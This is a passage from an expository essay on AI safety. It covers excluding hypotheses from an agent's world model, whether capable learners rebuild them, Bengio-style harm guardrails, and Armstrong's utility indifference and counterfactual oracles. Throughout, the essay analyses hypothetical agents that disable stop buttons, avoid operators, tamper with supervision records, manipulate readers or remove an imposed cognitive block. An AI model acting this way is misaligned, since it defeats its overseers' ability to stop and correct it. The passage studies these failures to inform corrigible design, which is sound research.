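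The same theory also shows how excluding hypotheses could make good behaviour permanent. In Xu and colleagues' deception game, deceiving wins or loses 100. An agent that can consider only detection chances of 90% or more expects at best −80 from deceiving, and no evidence can change its mind. An agent that can consider only chances of 10% or less keeps deceiving, whatever the evidence. If the real chance is 70%, its failures raise its estimate to 10% but no further, so it still expects to gain 80 from each deception while losing 40 on average. If the permitted range includes the break-even chance of 45%, the theory can't rule out deception, because an agent that has been honest has no data on detection and may still hold a low estimate.

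The honest agent never deceives anyone, so it never sees anything that contradicts its false belief, and no other part of its world model has to compensate for the error. In Esponda and Pouzo's framework, this is because actions the agent doesn't take have no weight in the divergence. The stop button is a harder case, because the robot keeps being halted whatever it believes. Excluding hypotheses about the results of actions the agent will never take may therefore be more stable than excluding hypotheses about the causes of things it regularly sees. The designer still has to know in advance which beliefs lead to good behaviour.

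### How learning can make decisions worse

A false belief that an agent can't revise may distort its other beliefs. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) analyses people who overestimate their own ability, are certain of that estimate, and learn about everything else by Bayes' rule. In effect, they assign zero probability to their true ability.

One of their examples is a manager deciding how much work to delegate to a teammate. To put numbers on their argument, suppose that output is the sum of the two people's abilities, minus 0.8 times the gap between the amount delegated and the teammate's ability. Both abilities are actually 10, so delegating 10 produces 20, but the manager is certain that hers is 11.

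If company rules fix delegation at 10, she expects 21, gets 20, and concludes that her teammate's ability is about 9.4. This is unfair to the teammate but doesn't reduce output. If she can choose how much to delegate, she delegates 9.4, and output falls to about 19.6. She doesn't see that her own decision caused this, so she lowers her estimate to about 9.0 and delegates less again. The process stops when she rates the teammate at 5 and delegates 5, because the team then produces 16, exactly what she expects from abilities of 11 and 5. An error of 1 about her own ability has led to an error of 5 about her teammate's and reduced output by 4 units.

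Heidhues and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly general conditions, and that the agent ends up further from the truth when mistakes matter more. If each unit of error in delegation reduced output by only 0.5, the manager's estimate of her teammate would settle at 8 and the team would produce 19. Underconfidence is much less harmful. A manager certain that her ability was 9 would overrate her teammate and delegate too much, but the resulting fall in output would pull her estimate of the teammate back down. It would settle at about 10.6, and the team would lose less than half a unit of output.

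*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) found the self-defeating pattern in a laboratory. Overconfident participants repeatedly chose poorly, misread the results and became more wrong about their situation.

A robot that doesn't know about its stop button resembles the overconfident manager, because it expects 10 from each task and gets 7. Suppose it attributes the shortfall to its battery and drives more slowly to save power. If this gives the operator more time to press the button, there will be more halts, and the robot may become more convinced that the battery is at fault. Whether this happens depends on the details, but the possibility means that a designer can't assume the harm from excluding a hypothesis will stay as small as the original error.

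The manager can still decide correctly if the two abilities affect output and the right decision only through a single combined quantity, because she can then underrate her teammate by exactly as much as she overrates herself. More generally, excluding the truth can be harmless when errors in the permitted hypotheses cancel out the effect. Otherwise, the damage may be hard to detect from the agent's own observations. In the long run the manager predicts average output correctly. Heidhues and colleagues show that her beliefs would also pass a statistical test comparing the random variation she thinks she sees with the true variation, so a monitor that watched only for surprising results would find nothing wrong.

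### Slower learning

The coin agent ended up with the better of its two hypotheses, but in larger hypothesis spaces a Bayesian learner can fail to settle on the best one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, demonstrated this on a simple curve-fitting problem. Half of the data points lie exactly at $(0, 0)$. For the rest, $x$ is random and $y$ is noise around zero. The learner can fit a flat line or more complicated curves, but all its hypotheses assume equal noise everywhere. The best hypothesis is a flat line at zero, which starts with plenty of prior weight. But with more data, the posterior moves to more and more complicated curves, and its predictions of $y$ are poor.

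The points at $(0, 0)$ cause the bad predictions, even though they lie exactly on the correct, flat line. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the learner only on the other points, it did very well. A weighted average of many curves can imitate uneven noise, which no single permitted curve can do, so the average gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does. Bayes' rule therefore favors the average, even though it predicts $y$ less well.

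Some theorems guarantee better behaviour. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended Berk's result to very large hypothesis spaces, under conditions on the size of the space and on how much prior weight lies near the best hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the strongest results of this kind require much stricter conditions than are needed when the truth is in the hypothesis space.

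Their remedy is to learn more slowly, by raising each probability in Bayes' rule to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w(h \mid e) \propto w(h)\,h(e)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary Bayesian learning, and with $\eta = 0$ the agent never learns. For the coin agent, $\eta = 0.4$ would reduce the odds after 100 tosses from 640 million to one to about 3,300 to one. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, sets $\eta$ from the data. In one of their curve-fitting examples, it set $\eta$ to about 0.4 and predicted far better than ordinary Bayes. When the truth was in the space, it did hardly any worse. These tests used artificial data, and Grünwald and van Ommen say more study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar failures.

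Bervoets and colleagues slow learning down in a different way. After each observation, their agent moves its weights only part of the way towards those given by Bayes' rule, and the steps get smaller over time. They prove that its predictions converge to those of the best *mixture* of the permitted hypotheses, whereas an ordinary Bayesian's converge to those of the best single hypothesis. The slow version of the coin agent ends up with a quarter of its weight on a 20% chance of heads and three quarters on a 60% chance. Its predicted chance of heads is $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.5$, which is correct even though its hypotheses still don't include a fair coin.

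This helps capability, and Bervoets and colleagues suggest that statisticians might deliberately choose a misspecified hypothesis space because it is easier to compute with. But it makes safety harder. In another of their examples, every hypothesis treats diet and sleep as unrelated, yet a mixture of those hypotheses can still predict that they go together. A designer who wants an agent to be unable to predict something would therefore have to check every mixture of the permitted hypotheses as well as each one separately. Still, an agent can predict correctly without knowing the truth. The slow coin agent gives two heads in a row a probability of 28%, when the right answer is 25%, so its longer plans would still contain errors.

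### Safety guarantees that need the truth

Some proposed safeguards stop working when the true theory is missing from the agent's hypothesis space. Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that blocks any action whose probability of harm is too high. Nobody knows which theory of the world is true, so the guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the real probability of harm can't be higher than the guardrail's estimate.

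To decide what counts as plausible, the guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory stays on the list forever, provided that

$$\alpha < \delta \times (\text{prior weight of the true theory})$$

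If the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0005. If the designer has cut the true theory's prior weight to one in a million, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00000005. The list will then tend to include many theories that the data have nearly ruled out, and any one of them can block an action. If the prior weight is zero, no value of $\alpha$ gives a guarantee.

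Even when the truth is among the hypotheses, the guarantee can leave the agent with few permitted actions. Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too large. The agent started with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about how the payouts work, including the true one. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged the hypotheses' estimates of harm.

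Bengio and colleagues note that when the truth is missing, one of their convergence results still holds with the closest available theories in its place. But a theory that is close to the truth on ordinary data can still be far from it on the rare events that matter most. For example, if ten tails in a row would cause an accident, the coin agent that is certain of 60% heads underestimates the chance of an accident by a factor of about nine.

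In the blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio calls missing a plausible hypothesis the "really serious danger" for this kind of system. A hypothesis that wrongly predicts harm only makes the system too cautious, but a missing hypothesis can make it confidently wrong about what is safe. The system also can't find the gap by sampling from its own hypotheses, because it almost never produces the one it lacks. Bengio suggests having the AI read all the theories people have written down, so that it would miss only what humans also miss. This is close to the opposite of excluding human minds, because the scientific literature contains a great deal about them.

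Excluding hypotheses about an AI's influence on its own supervision would create a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm occurs and the other about when somebody records it. No data can separate them as long as the records are accurate, so a sufficiently inclusive guardrail keeps both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But it may approve an action that corrupts the records if the designer has removed that theory to keep the AI from thinking about tampering.

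A designer might avoid the conflict by using two systems, an agent with a restricted hypothesis space and a guardrail with a full one. The guardrail would contain the knowledge the designer wanted to keep from the agent, so the designer would have to prevent that knowledge from leaking. That may be easier than controlling a single system that has the knowledge and also makes plans, but the proofs don't cover it.

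### Hypotheses that cover only part of the world

Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to get such bounds from partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a researcher writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, offers one approach. A hypothesis in this framework is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if reality stays within the set. A hypothesis can therefore be true while leaving a lot unspecified. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), for example, some hypotheses make predictions about only one recommended action in each situation. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case. A coin agent whose hypothesis is that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60% would refuse an even bet on heads, because it would lose on average if the chance were 40%.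 The Bayesian agent certain of 60% would accept.

The guarantees are weaker in return. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which studies repeated choices among options with uncertain payoffs, compares the learner with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. This standard is easier to meet than matching the best action in the actual environment, so an agent could meet it and still miss opportunities that its hypotheses don't describe.

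Partial hypotheses reduce the damage from ignorance, but they don't provide the safety benefit of a false belief. Suppose the robot knows only that its stop button halts it somewhere between 0% and 30% of the time, and that disabling the button prevents this. In the worst case, the robot gets 7 by leaving the button alone and 9 by disabling it, so it disables the button. The original exclusion worked because the robot was sure the button did nothing.

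## Whether a capable learner rebuilds the excluded hypothesis

A designer can make a robot certain that its stop button does nothing, but the button will keep halting it, and the robot will keep looking for the best explanation its designer has left available. Yudkowsky's basement example suggests how good that explanation might become. To fill in the details, suppose an AI may not model anything in your basement but has to predict your electricity use. A freezer there would draw about 100 extra watts several times an hour, and more often in summer. The AI will predict well if it adds an unexplained load with this pattern. If it also learns that the load rises on days you go to the supermarket, it has effectively modeled the freezer.

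Mathematical facts are even harder to exclude. An unlimited number of calculations would show a mathematician that 333 isn't prime. A filter that interrupts every multiplication that comes to 333 must first compute which ones do, so it would contain the fact that the designer wanted to exclude.

### From conspiracy to miracle

In an AI safety thought experiment, an agent assigns zero prior probability to President Kennedy being assassinated. If the agent had run Kennedy's security in Dallas, it would have sent the bodyguards home. After the shooting, it decides that the films are fake, the witnesses are deluded and the body is a double's. It expects the conspirators to confess or make a mistake. When they don't, it concludes that the conspiracy is extremely thorough and starts to expect new evidence to support the official story.

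If the agent investigates for long enough, it finds even a perfect conspiracy harder to believe than a miracle in which Oswald missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. The agent looks for other miracles, finds none, and concludes that there was only one, which left no physical trace. After that, its expectations are almost identical to everyone else's.

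To put numbers on this, suppose the miracle starts 30 bits behind the conspiracy, which makes it about a billion times less likely. Suppose also that each new inquiry would have a 29% chance of exposing a conspiracy. An inquiry that finds nothing then costs the conspiracy hypothesis about half a bit and costs the miracle nothing. After $n$ such inquiries, the odds in favour of the miracle are

$$2^{\,n/2\,-\,30}$$

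The odds are even after 60 inquiries and about a thousand to one in favor of the miracle after 80. Making the miracle another billion times less likely at the start would only delay even odds until the 120th inquiry. The same arithmetic applies to any substitute hypothesis that predicts better than its rivals.

The agent is most dangerous early on, when it has no good substitute for the excluded hypothesis and dismisses the bodyguards. A broader exclusion might not last any longer. An agent that couldn't conceive of any assassination would still have to explain the deaths of four American presidents. It could learn that presidents tend to die when certain armed strangers get close to them, and it might then guard the next president quite well.

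### Near-duplicates of the truth

A learner can make up for the exclusion of a true hypothesis if its hypothesis space contains near-duplicates of it. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, discusses a learner that considers every possible fraction of black ravens equally likely. There are infinitely many fractions, so the hypothesis that exactly 100% of ravens are black has a prior of zero, and no number of black ravens can confirm it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses the term "soft hypothesis" for the claim that the fraction is 100% or very close to it. The learner can become confident in a soft hypothesis. After seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, it is 99.996% sure that at least 99% of ravens are black, and 99.9% sure that the next one will be.

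The missing hypothesis still matters for long-range predictions. The same learner gives only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 ravens will all be black. A learner that started with half its weight on "all ravens are black" would give 99.95%. Excluding a hypothesis may therefore impair long-range plans well after it stops affecting the next prediction.

Hutter's mathematics also shows what happens in the richest hypothesis space that theorists commonly study, the space of all programs, with the same $2^{-K}$ prior as AIXI. Call the truth $\mu$, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of its shortest program. The learner predicts with $\xi$, the weighted average of all its hypotheses. An average of this kind is at least as large as the contribution of any one member, so for every hypothesis $\nu$ and all data $x$,

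$$\xi(x) \ge w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$$

If the truth is in the space, we can put $\mu$ in place of $\nu$ and take logarithms. This bounds the learner's total error, which is the KL divergence over the first $n$ observations taken together:

$$D_n(\mu \,\|\, \xi) \le \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} = K(\mu)\ln 2$$

The bound doesn't depend on $n$, so the total error stays finite however long the learner runs.

Now suppose a designer deletes every program that computes the truth. (No algorithm can find them all, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing, but suppose the designer manages it.) The space still contains a program that computes the truth up to step $n$ and then does something else, such as predicting only zeros. Writing it takes the program for $\mu$, a description of $n$, and some fixed number of bits $c$ for the instruction to switch. For the first $n$ steps,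 it makes exactly the same predictions as the truth, so the same argument gives

$$D_n(\mu \,\|\, \xi') \le \big(K(\mu) + K(n) + c\big)\ln 2$$

where $\xi'$ is the learner's average after the deletion and $K(n)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $n$.

Apart from the constant, the deletion raises the bound only by $K(n)$. Hutter gives an upper limit on $K(n)$ of roughly $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$, which is about 29 bits for a million observations. The real increase can be smaller, because the program may switch at any point after step $n$, and round numbers have short descriptions. For example, $2^{20}$ (just over a million) takes about 9 bits to describe, and $2^{40}$ (just over a trillion) takes about 10.

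For the robot, one such substitute would be "the button works until my 1,048,576th task". A robot that believes this will disable the button today, for the same reason as a robot that knows the truth. Another near-duplicate has a halting rate of 30.1% instead of the true 30%. This hypothesis would take about 290,000 tasks to fall one bit behind the truth.

The argument is about an idealised learner that only makes predictions and has unlimited computing power. The argument also bounds the learner's total error without guaranteeing that any particular prediction is accurate. Hutter points out that even when its hypothesis space contains the truth, such a learner is less confident at "magic numbers". After a long run of ones, it gives a break at step $2^{20}$ a higher probability than a break at a typical step nearby, because a program that ends the run there is shorter.

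### Deleting everything near the truth

A designer can prevent all this by also deleting the near-duplicates. Suppose the robot may not consider any hypothesis on which it halts in more than 5% of tasks, but it actually halts in 30%. Even the best remaining hypothesis then predicts worse than the true one by about 0.47 bits per task. The total error is now about 470 bits after 1,000 tasks and keeps growing at the same rate. More data won't help because, by Berk's theorem, the robot settles on the closest hypothesis it has left.

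The robot's error about the halting rate causes other errors because other facts depend on that rate. The robot expects to finish at least 95 of its next 100 deliveries and finishes about 70. It promises customers the wrong delivery times and charges its battery for journeys it won't complete. Because of the same dependence, if the designer lets the robot predict any of these things correctly, it can work backwards to the halting rate and rebuild the excluded hypothesis.

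*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) ties capability to knowledge more directly. It proves that anyone who can watch how a sufficiently capable agent pursues different goals can work out how its environment behaves. For example, an observer could let the robot choose between beeping and then trying to have at most 20 halts in its next 100 tasks, or flashing a light and then trying to have more than 20. A robot that is good at achieving such goals has to pick the likelier one. By raising the number until the robot switches from flashing to beeping, at around 30, the observer learns that the robot halts about 30% of the time.

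If $P$ is the true probability of some change in the environment and $\hat{P}$ is the observer's estimate, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. If an agent can handle goals of 101 steps and succeeds at least half as often as a perfect agent, and the halting rate is 30%, then its behaviour must reveal that rate to within about 9 percentage points. An agent that always behaved as if the button did nothing couldn't be this capable.

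Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The procedure recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although the proof for agents that act at random requires $\delta$ below one half. The extended theorem still assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a robot that somebody might switch off permanently.

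For a designer, the important condition is that the agent must be good at goals whose success depends on the excluded fact. A robot that is bad at those goals could still be good at others. Richens and colleagues also stress that their theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains a model of the world, not how the agent uses it.

### Whether the danger returns with the predictions

A robot that predicts its halts correctly isn't necessarily dangerous. Its behaviour depends on what its substitute hypothesis implies about its own actions. Suppose again that finishing a task is worth 10 and that any countermeasure costs 1. Here are three substitutes that all predict halts in 30% of tasks:

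| Substitute hypothesis | Value of doing nothing | Best countermeasure | Value of countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults stop the motor | 7 | None works | 6 |
| The motor stops when the operator reaches for the casing | 7 | Keep the operator away | 9 |
| Pressure on a red disc interrupts the current in a wire | 7 | Bypass the wire | 9 |

A robot that attributes its stops to random faults leaves its button alone and correctly expects 7, which is the best result a designer could hope for. A robot that attributes them to the operator's hand ignores the button but starts avoiding people. A robot that attributes them to the wire disables its stop button again, even though it never had the concept of a stop button.

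If the robot records only whether it halted, its data can't separate these hypotheses. If it has a camera, it can see that the halts follow the operator's hand. The random-fault hypothesis then loses about 0.88 bits per task to the other two, so even a 30-bit head start disappears after about 34 tasks. Ordinary footage won't distinguish the hand hypothesis from the wire hypothesis. But if a technician disconnects the button for a day and the operator's hand no longer stops the motor, only the wire hypothesis still fits the data.

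Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that continues to do well after many different changes to its environment must have learned an approximate *causal* model. Such a model describes what would happen if somebody intervened, as well as what usually happens together. The theorem assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect its environment, so it doesn't directly apply to a robot that can bypass its own wires. It does suggest that a robot designed to cope with repairs, rewiring and new operators will tend to find the more dangerous substitutes. A designer could try to keep the robot on the random-fault hypothesis by hiding the operator from its camera, but the robot would then be worse at working around people.

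### When rebuilding fails

A learner with too little memory may have no good substitute for the excluded hypothesis. The argument about near-duplicates assumes room for both the truth and an instruction to switch, which a learner with only a handful of hypotheses lacks. In a larger learner, a penalty on memory can sometimes keep the unwanted hypotheses out.

Rebuilding also takes data. A substitute that starts 30 bits behind and gains half a bit per observation is still 25 bits behind after 10 observations, a factor of over 30 million. A designer could therefore preserve an exclusion by wiping the agent's memory often enough, but the agent would also lose everything else it had learned.

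Rare button presses offer less protection than they might seem to. Suppose the operator presses the button only once in 1,000 tasks. The random-fault hypothesis assigns each halt that probability, so with each halt it loses about 10 bits relative to a hypothesis that predicts halts from the operator's hand. Three halts erase a 30-bit lead. However, a capable agent may not need to learn about such rare presses. For the same 101-step goals as before, the bound of Richens and colleagues allows an error of about 0.6 percentage points. The probability of a press is only 0.1%, so the agent could treat presses as impossible and still be as capable as the theorem requires.

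Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about how the environment works. Such an agent would need the excluded hypothesis less, but it would be useless for most long tasks.

Exclusion is easiest when nothing else depends on the excluded fact. An AI that never considers the number in a sealed envelope loses nothing and gets no evidence from which to infer it. Distant superintelligences are close to this case, but an AI might think of them through reasoning alone, and the arithmetic about observations doesn't measure how likely that is.

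### An AI that notices the gap

The 2024 essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that an AI would find such a block and remove it. It imagines an AI slightly smarter than its creators, who have stopped it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a figure whose delayed messages suggest that he may not be on Earth. It realises that it can't assume its own creators are who they seem to be.

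When the AI tries to think the problem through, it notices "a strange cognitive block". Its creators probably put the block there to protect it, but the AI feels obliged to rule out the possibility that hostile superintelligences did so while posing as its creators. It therefore removes the block, and its designers lose control over how it handles the subject. The essay calls exclusions "metastable", meaning that they hold until something disturbs them. It recommends making the AI resistant to manipulation instead, though its author admits to having no idea how to do this.

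The essay acknowledges that it relies on one scenario, in which the AI removes the block because of a suspicion about distant superintelligences. But the block should prevent the AI from having that suspicion. The argument is therefore stronger against filtering an idea the AI can already represent than against deleting the idea from its hypothesis space. After a real deletion, an AI might still notice that it keeps failing to understand certain science fiction and suspect tampering. Whether it acted on that suspicion would depend on its goals, and Yudkowsky's definition allows for an AI that doesn't want to model the excluded subject.

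### Learners that add hypotheses

So far, the learner has been limited to the hypotheses its designer left it. People regularly think of new ones, and philosophers and economists have worked out how a rational learner should add them to those it already has. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which favours the careless kitchen by 3.2 million to one, but even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about three times in 10,000. It then occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated.

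A standard Bayesian can't use this idea, because a hypothesis that wasn't in the space at the start has a probability of zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a "catch-all" hypothesis for everything the learner hasn't thought of yet. A new hypothesis gets its probability from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep the same odds relative to each other. If the inspector decides that contamination should have had a prior of 1%, with the rest divided equally between the two kinds of kitchen, the five tests raise its probability to about 98%.

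A learner like this could restore a deleted hypothesis very quickly. Once a robot thinks of the possibility that its button works, it can apply the idea to every halt it remembers, so it may need no new data.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found that this method can keep a learner from ever settling on the truth, even after somebody has proposed it, because false hypotheses tailored to past data can keep arriving and each can take a share of the probability. Their solution gives a new hypothesis no credit for explaining old data and limits the total prior probability available to new hypotheses. Under this rule, the inspector's contamination hypothesis would start at 1% after the five tests, and three more positive tests would raise it to about 56%. The robot would likewise need to see new halts before it believed in its button,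 so the rule would slow rebuilding but not prevent it.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes a change even closer to the robot's situation. A decision-maker may know about an action and an outcome but consider it impossible that one leads to the other. Its example is French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever, a connection the doctors had never considered. According to the theory, when people discover such a link, its probability rises from zero and all the old possibilities shrink in proportion, but the theory doesn't determine how much probability the new link gets. If a robot had put 60% on a weak battery and 40% on a worn motor, and then gave the button 50%, the battery would fall to 30% and the motor to 20%.

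In later work, Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to discover things they can't currently imagine. An AI with this attitude might search for what its designers had left out. But Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that neither their account nor Wenmackers and Romeijn's covers how learners come up with new hypotheses. Experiments are needed to find out how often an AI would think of a deleted hypothesis, and researchers have begun to test this with language models.

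## Agents designed to disregard part of their own influence

A learner looks for a substitute for an excluded hypothesis because it predicts badly without one. A designer can remove the need for a substitute by letting the agent learn an accurate model and changing only how it uses that model to make decisions. The agent then predicts that people will press its stop button or read its answers, but chooses its actions as if they won't.

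### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. An AI with plans of its own would try to take control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong wanted the AI not to care whether the explosives went off. A designer who knew how the AI scored a successful rebellion could achieve this by giving an explosion the same score, but would simply lower the score for rebellion instead. Armstrong therefore looked for a correction that doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's goals.

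Suppose a random event, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether the explosives go off. The correction compares outcomes that share the same history up to the measurement. If $u$ is the AI's original score for an outcome with an explosion, the new score is

$$v = u - U_{\text{explosion}} + U_{\text{no explosion}}$$

where each $U$ is the average original score over all the ways that history could continue. Outcomes without an explosion keep their original score. A plan worth 10 if nothing explodes and 0 otherwise now averages 10 in both cases, and a plan worth 7 if nothing explodes averages 7 in both. The AI prefers the first plan however likely an explosion is, and it gains nothing by disarming the explosives. Armstrong proves that the probability of an explosion has no effect on any decision the AI makes before the measurement.

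The AI may still rebel, but if it does, it will probably leave the explosives alone, because disarming them adds a step that could fail and the AI counts an explosion as no worse than success. The proof also holds only up to the measurement. After that, the correction is a fixed number, so an AI with a few seconds left before the explosion would gain by cutting the fuse.

Giving the stop-button robot a reward of 10 whenever it stops has the same effect, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows how a natural way of setting the amount can fail. Suppose the reward for stopping equals what the robot would have earned by carrying on after it met the operator. This might be 6 if going past the operator's desk slows the robot down, while taking a back corridor would earn it 9. The robot will stop willingly if it meets the operator, but it will take the back corridor to avoid the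 meeting. To prevent this, the reward for stopping has to equal the 9 the robot could get by avoiding shutdown altogether.

### Caring about one unlikely event

A later version of the idea is simpler. Let $X$ be an unlikely event and $A$ the agent's action. If $X$ happens, the agent's score is $u(X, A)$. If it doesn't, the score is a constant $C$, whatever the agent did. The expected score is

$$P(\text{not } X)\cdot C + P(X)\cdot u(X, A)$$

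If the agent can't change the probability of $X$, the first term is the same for every action and $P(X)$ only scales the second, so the formula ranks actions exactly as $u(X, A)$ does. The agent therefore acts as if $X$ were certain, even though it knows that $X$ will almost certainly not happen.

Take an oracle, an AI meant only to answer questions, that can give an honest answer or a manipulative one. A random device erases one message in 1,000 before anybody reads it, and $X$ is the event that the device erases this one. With $C = 0$, the scores are:

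| Answer | Score if erased | Score if read | Expected score without indifference | Expected score with indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Manipulative | 3 | 100 | 99.9 | 0.003 |

The oracle manipulates its readers unless it is made indifferent, in which case it answers honestly. The honest answer scores 0.002 higher whatever the value of $C$. Setting $C$ to 50, for example, would add 49.95 to both figures in the last column. A perfect maximiser would choose the honest answer, but a real learning system might have trouble detecting such a small difference, and rarer erasures would make it even smaller.

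The result depends on the oracle having no influence over the device. With $C = 0$, an honest answer that also doubled the chance of erasure would score 0.010, so the oracle would have a reason to tamper with the device. With $C = 100$, it would try to prevent erasures instead. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event "unriggable" if the agent's actions cannot change its probability.

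### Is this just a false belief?

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent that acts as if an unriggable event were impossible behaves exactly like an agent with true beliefs that gets a constant score whenever the event happens. For example, someone convinced that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds, and so will someone who knows the coin is fair but whose winnings don't depend on the bet if it lands heads.

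The main example is a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's apparent age is correct two-thirds of the time. A human checks 1% of guests, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. It gets the most reward by giving everybody a wristband, which yields an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for judging honestly.

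Now suppose the robot is scored only on guests whom the human checks. If a guest looks adult, giving them a wristband earns an average of 1/3 (2/3 from drinks minus 1/3 in fines), which is more than the 0 from refusing. If a guest looks too young, a wristband earns an average of −1/3, so the robot refuses. The robot behaves as if the human checked every guest, although it knows the human checks only 1% of them.

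True beliefs still have an advantage over false ones. An oracle that really believed nobody would read its messages would see evidence against that belief every time a reader quoted one, and would start looking for another hypothesis. An indifferent oracle has no such reason to look, because it predicts its readers correctly. But it also has the knowledge that an exclusion would have removed, and if its scoring rule changes, it can immediately use that knowledge to manipulate people.

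True beliefs also don't guarantee sensible behaviour. Suppose $X$ is "the printer has no ink" and the oracle then sees its answer come out of the printer. It cares only about worlds without ink, so it acts on the remote chance that its camera is faulty, much as a deluded oracle would.

A design called "false thermodynamic miracles" avoids this by using an event that no later observation can rule out. A signal passes along a wire through a noisy gas, and the random motion of the molecules has a tiny chance of replacing it with another signal. Suppose the signal is a 100-digit binary code that switches on a second AI. The first AI cares only about worlds in which the gas replaced the code with random digits. The chance that random digits match the code is $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$, so the first AI plans as if the second will stay off.

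The code then arrives intact, as the first AI expected. The first AI now cares only about worlds in which the gas happened to write the same code again. The second AI is running in those worlds, so the first AI accepts this and plans accordingly, without having to doubt its sensors or assume a conspiracy.

The event should also reveal nothing about the past. Suppose a firm asks an oracle to forecast its profit, and $X$ is "nobody reads the forecast". Profit will be 10 million in a normal year, or 2 million if the office has burned down. If a fire is the only thing that would leave the forecast unread, the oracle will forecast 2 million. Adding a device that erases one message in 1,000 at random mostly fixes this. If the chance of a fire is one in 100,000, fires account for only about 1% of unread forecasts, and the oracle's answer rises to 9.92 million. Defining $X$ as an erasure by the device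 removes the remaining error. (An agent that can't believe in Kennedy's assassination has the opposite problem, because it ends up with a strange past and ordinary expectations about the future.)

Armstrong had another reason to prefer a quantum event for his original correction. If the AI could work out the result in advance, one of the two averages would cover only impossible worlds, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

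### Oracles that answer as if nobody will read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the erasure idea into a training procedure for what they call a counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read its answer. Occasionally a random event hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world, compares this with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If $I_E$ is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the oracle's answer, one suitable reward is

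$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

The oracle maximises this by answering with the average value of $F$ in worlds where nobody sees the answer. It gets no reward in worlds where someone reads the answer, so it gains nothing by persuading readers to release it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram of two parallel worlds, in which no arrow leads from the world with readers to the reward. Unlike a self-unaware oracle, this one can have a fully accurate model of itself and of the effects of its answers.

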